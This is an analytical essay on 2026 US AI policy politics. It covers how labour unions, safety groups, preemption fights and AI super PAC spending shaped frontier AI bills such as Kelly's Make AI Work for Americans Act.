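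At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley continued to call for new AI rules and promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. These positions put him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Such liability would not help workers replaced by software that works as intended.

According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress might plausibly have passed before the election was a fairly weak one on household electricity costs.

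### Kelly's bill and the compensation route

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, avoids these disputes by not regulating AI. It would tax technology companies and put the money into an AI Horizon Fund for apprenticeships, national service jobs, training and benefits.

The endorsements that Senator Mark Kelly's office published show what each group hoped to get. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, praised "putting working people at the table". A Teamsters local in Arizona welcomed the support for apprenticeships, which unions often help to run. Weingarten mentioned the tax, the training and a voice for labour. Endorsements also came from a local of the food workers' union, UFCW; Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft; and Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy.

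The bill has a wide range of supporters because it doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI. It would raise taxes on frontier developers but would not require safety tests. The tax makes the bill hard to pass because many members of Congress oppose new taxes, and some firms that accept retraining will object to paying for it.

| Option | Who backs it | What occupational groups want from it |
|---|---|---|
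| SB 1047 (California, 2024; vetoed) | AI safety groups, SAG-AFTRA, entertainers | Nothing specific to their jobs |
| Ban on state AI laws (2025; removed 99–1) | AI industry, Senator Cruz | Its defeat, to keep state laws on voices, surveillance and automated decisions |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members | Removal of preemption; some value the training money |
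| S.2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Its two sponsors, safety campaigners | No prominent demand, though it counts harm to labour markets as a risk |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (2026) | Kelly, Teamsters, teachers' union | Training, apprenticeships, benefits and a say in how the money is spent |

### Added votes, bargaining and diversion

Unions have so far endorsed frontier AI rules without bringing the votes that supporters hope for. SB 1047 failed despite a letter of support from SAG-AFTRA, and every federal safety bill stalled in September, the month Weingarten called for AI safety. An endorsement may still matter to a legislator already leaning towards yes, but it did not decide any of these cases.

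There is better evidence that occupational groups affect frontier AI bills through bargaining over preemption. Unions have opposed all three federal attempts to displace state laws, and none has passed. By helping to protect state laws on surveillance and automated firing, unions also helped to protect SB 53 and New York's frontier law, though few union members probably had those laws in mind. Unions have also made a federal frontier law harder to pass, because the members of Congress most willing to accept audits often want preemption in exchange.

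Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 50 senators would vote for audits of frontier developers with no preemption. Adding preemption brings in 15 senators who want a single set of national rules but loses 12 who listen to unions, leaving 53 of the 60 votes needed. If the sponsors then add a clear exemption for state workplace and licensing laws, eight of the 12 may come back, for a total of 61. The bill passes as long as no more than one of the 15 leaves over the exemption. In this example, the unions determine what kind of preemption the law contains by objecting to it, though they never asked for audits and gain nothing from them.

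Labour is also divided on preemption. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) says that the November jobs bill would remove the few means of control that local, state and tribal authorities have over data centres. The building unions support the bill and have deals to protect, including a labour agreement signed in April for a data-centre campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan, as Mills Rodrigo reports. These unions can consistently oppose preemption of workplace laws and favour preemption of local building decisions, but legislators who hear from both sides of the labour movement can use the disagreement to justify either position.

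The third possibility is that unions will divert their lobbying to the states. The June draft put Congress in charge of how companies build models and the states in charge of how people use them. If something like it becomes law, a union with a fixed lobbying budget will spend it in state capitals, where it can win human-review rules and limits on surveillance. It would have little reason to care whether the federal audits were strict. California in 2024 already looked a bit like this, though only one union and one governor were involved. Workers would be no worse off, but people who had counted on unions to defend frontier rules would lose that support. They would notice only when a later Congress tried to weaken the audits and few unions objected.

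### Jobs, safety and money in the midterms

Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, gave AI companies another way to affect these bills. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

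The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a candidate and state legislator, had co-written New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure from federal records, $21.3 million, which is over two-fifths of the $50.7 million it reports the two networks spent in the primaries.

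Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and had the endorsement of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, so the result was not a vote against frontier AI rules. Legislators elsewhere might still conclude, as the ads' funders may have intended, that writing such a rule invites $8 million of attack advertising.

Leading the Future's early ads attacked Bores's past work at the data company Palantir, which was a damaging connection in a Democratic primary because Palantir supplies immigration authorities. Neither jobs nor safety was the obvious theme of the advertising. Public First's arm for Democratic races is called the Jobs and Democracy PAC, so someone there thought that "jobs" would be more popular than "safety". Political advertisers choose subjects that move votes, so a pro-industry group that attacks a candidate over immigration probably doubts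 that voters would punish him for regulating AI.

The clearest AI message in the general election was about data centers. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, but many Republicans without AI industry backing also did badly in 2026, so the networks' record is weak evidence of how AI affected the races.

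Sledge reported a few days before the vote that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He linked the retreat to public anger over data centres and AI's threat to jobs. A researcher at Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

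The $79 million is much more than safety campaigners could raise without an AI company's help, and Public First depends heavily on one such company. Supporters of frontier AI rules therefore have reason to seek allies whose influence doesn't come from money.

### The dispute over a labour–safety alliance

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may get what it wants only by broadening its base. The AFL-CIO's unions have nearly 15 million members, offices in most congressional districts, and decades of experience getting people to hearings. Safety groups have researchers and some money but few members. The article begins with a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. AI-generated coverage illustrated the protest with a crowd in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, which presented opposition to AI as a concern about work, whatever the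 protesters' own reasons.

Labour and AI safety groups have some cooperation to build on. The Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and two other groups organised the spring letter to Congress about AI at work, and the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, signed only after they had sent it. The roles were reversed for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a safety group organised.

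Preemption gives the two sides something to oppose together. *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares it to NAFTA, which many industrial workers still blame for lost jobs. Tom Perriello, a former Democratic congressman writing from the campaign trail, describes a deep divide between how the public and the powerful think about AI. If voters come to see a technical argument about state and federal powers as another deal made without them, they could care about it in a way they don't care about frontier rules. The politics would then resemble NAFTA's, where people remember the losses but few know the agreement's terms.

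Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more worried. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, he expects AI's effect on jobs to dominate AI politics and says this presents safety advocates with a dilemma. They could gain support from a movement about jobs, but that movement will want rules that keep people in work. Such rules may slow useful software without restricting dangerous models. A law requiring a person to approve every insurance payment would protect Ruth, but it would make claims slower and more expensive and do nothing about a model that can break into a power company's network. Legislators who passed it might also feel they had dealt with AI.

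Leicht is open to helping workers. In the ChinaTalk interview *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he discusses how to protect them without "calcifying the economy" and considers subsidies for hiring junior staff. He argues that even a small amount of unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, especially if it removes entry-level office jobs for young people. In a separate essay, listed in his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, he writes that the effects on work will look normal before they look existential. Governments would therefore write their rules during that first phase, for ordinary problems.

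Leicht's forecast that jobs will dominate AI politics is also the best reply to his own warning. If he is right, safety advocates cannot prevent that by staying away for fear of tainting their cause. They can only decide whether to be present when legislators choose between a human-approval rule and something better targeted. They have some chance of getting safety tests into a union's bill if they have worked with the union for two years, but none if they have stayed away.

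Rules on AI use could in principle slow frontier development by reducing what developers earn from replacing workers. But frontier developers raise money on their expected worldwide earnings, which a few state laws on insurance or trucking would barely change. Someone who wants a pause therefore can't count on job protection laws to bring one about.

Unions also have grounds to be suspicious of safety groups. The Senate negotiators' September draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. A group that thinks extinction is possible might reasonably accept that deal, even though workers would lose their state protections. No such split appeared in June. ARI opposed the Great American AI Act and advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but still rejected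 it. But the June draft was weak by these groups' standards, which made it easy to reject. A harder case would be a bill that required testing before release, displaced only state frontier laws, and explicitly left all state laws on workplaces and licences in place. Unions would have little reason to oppose it, and the safety groups would have to decide among themselves whether one strong federal rule was worth the loss of three state ones.
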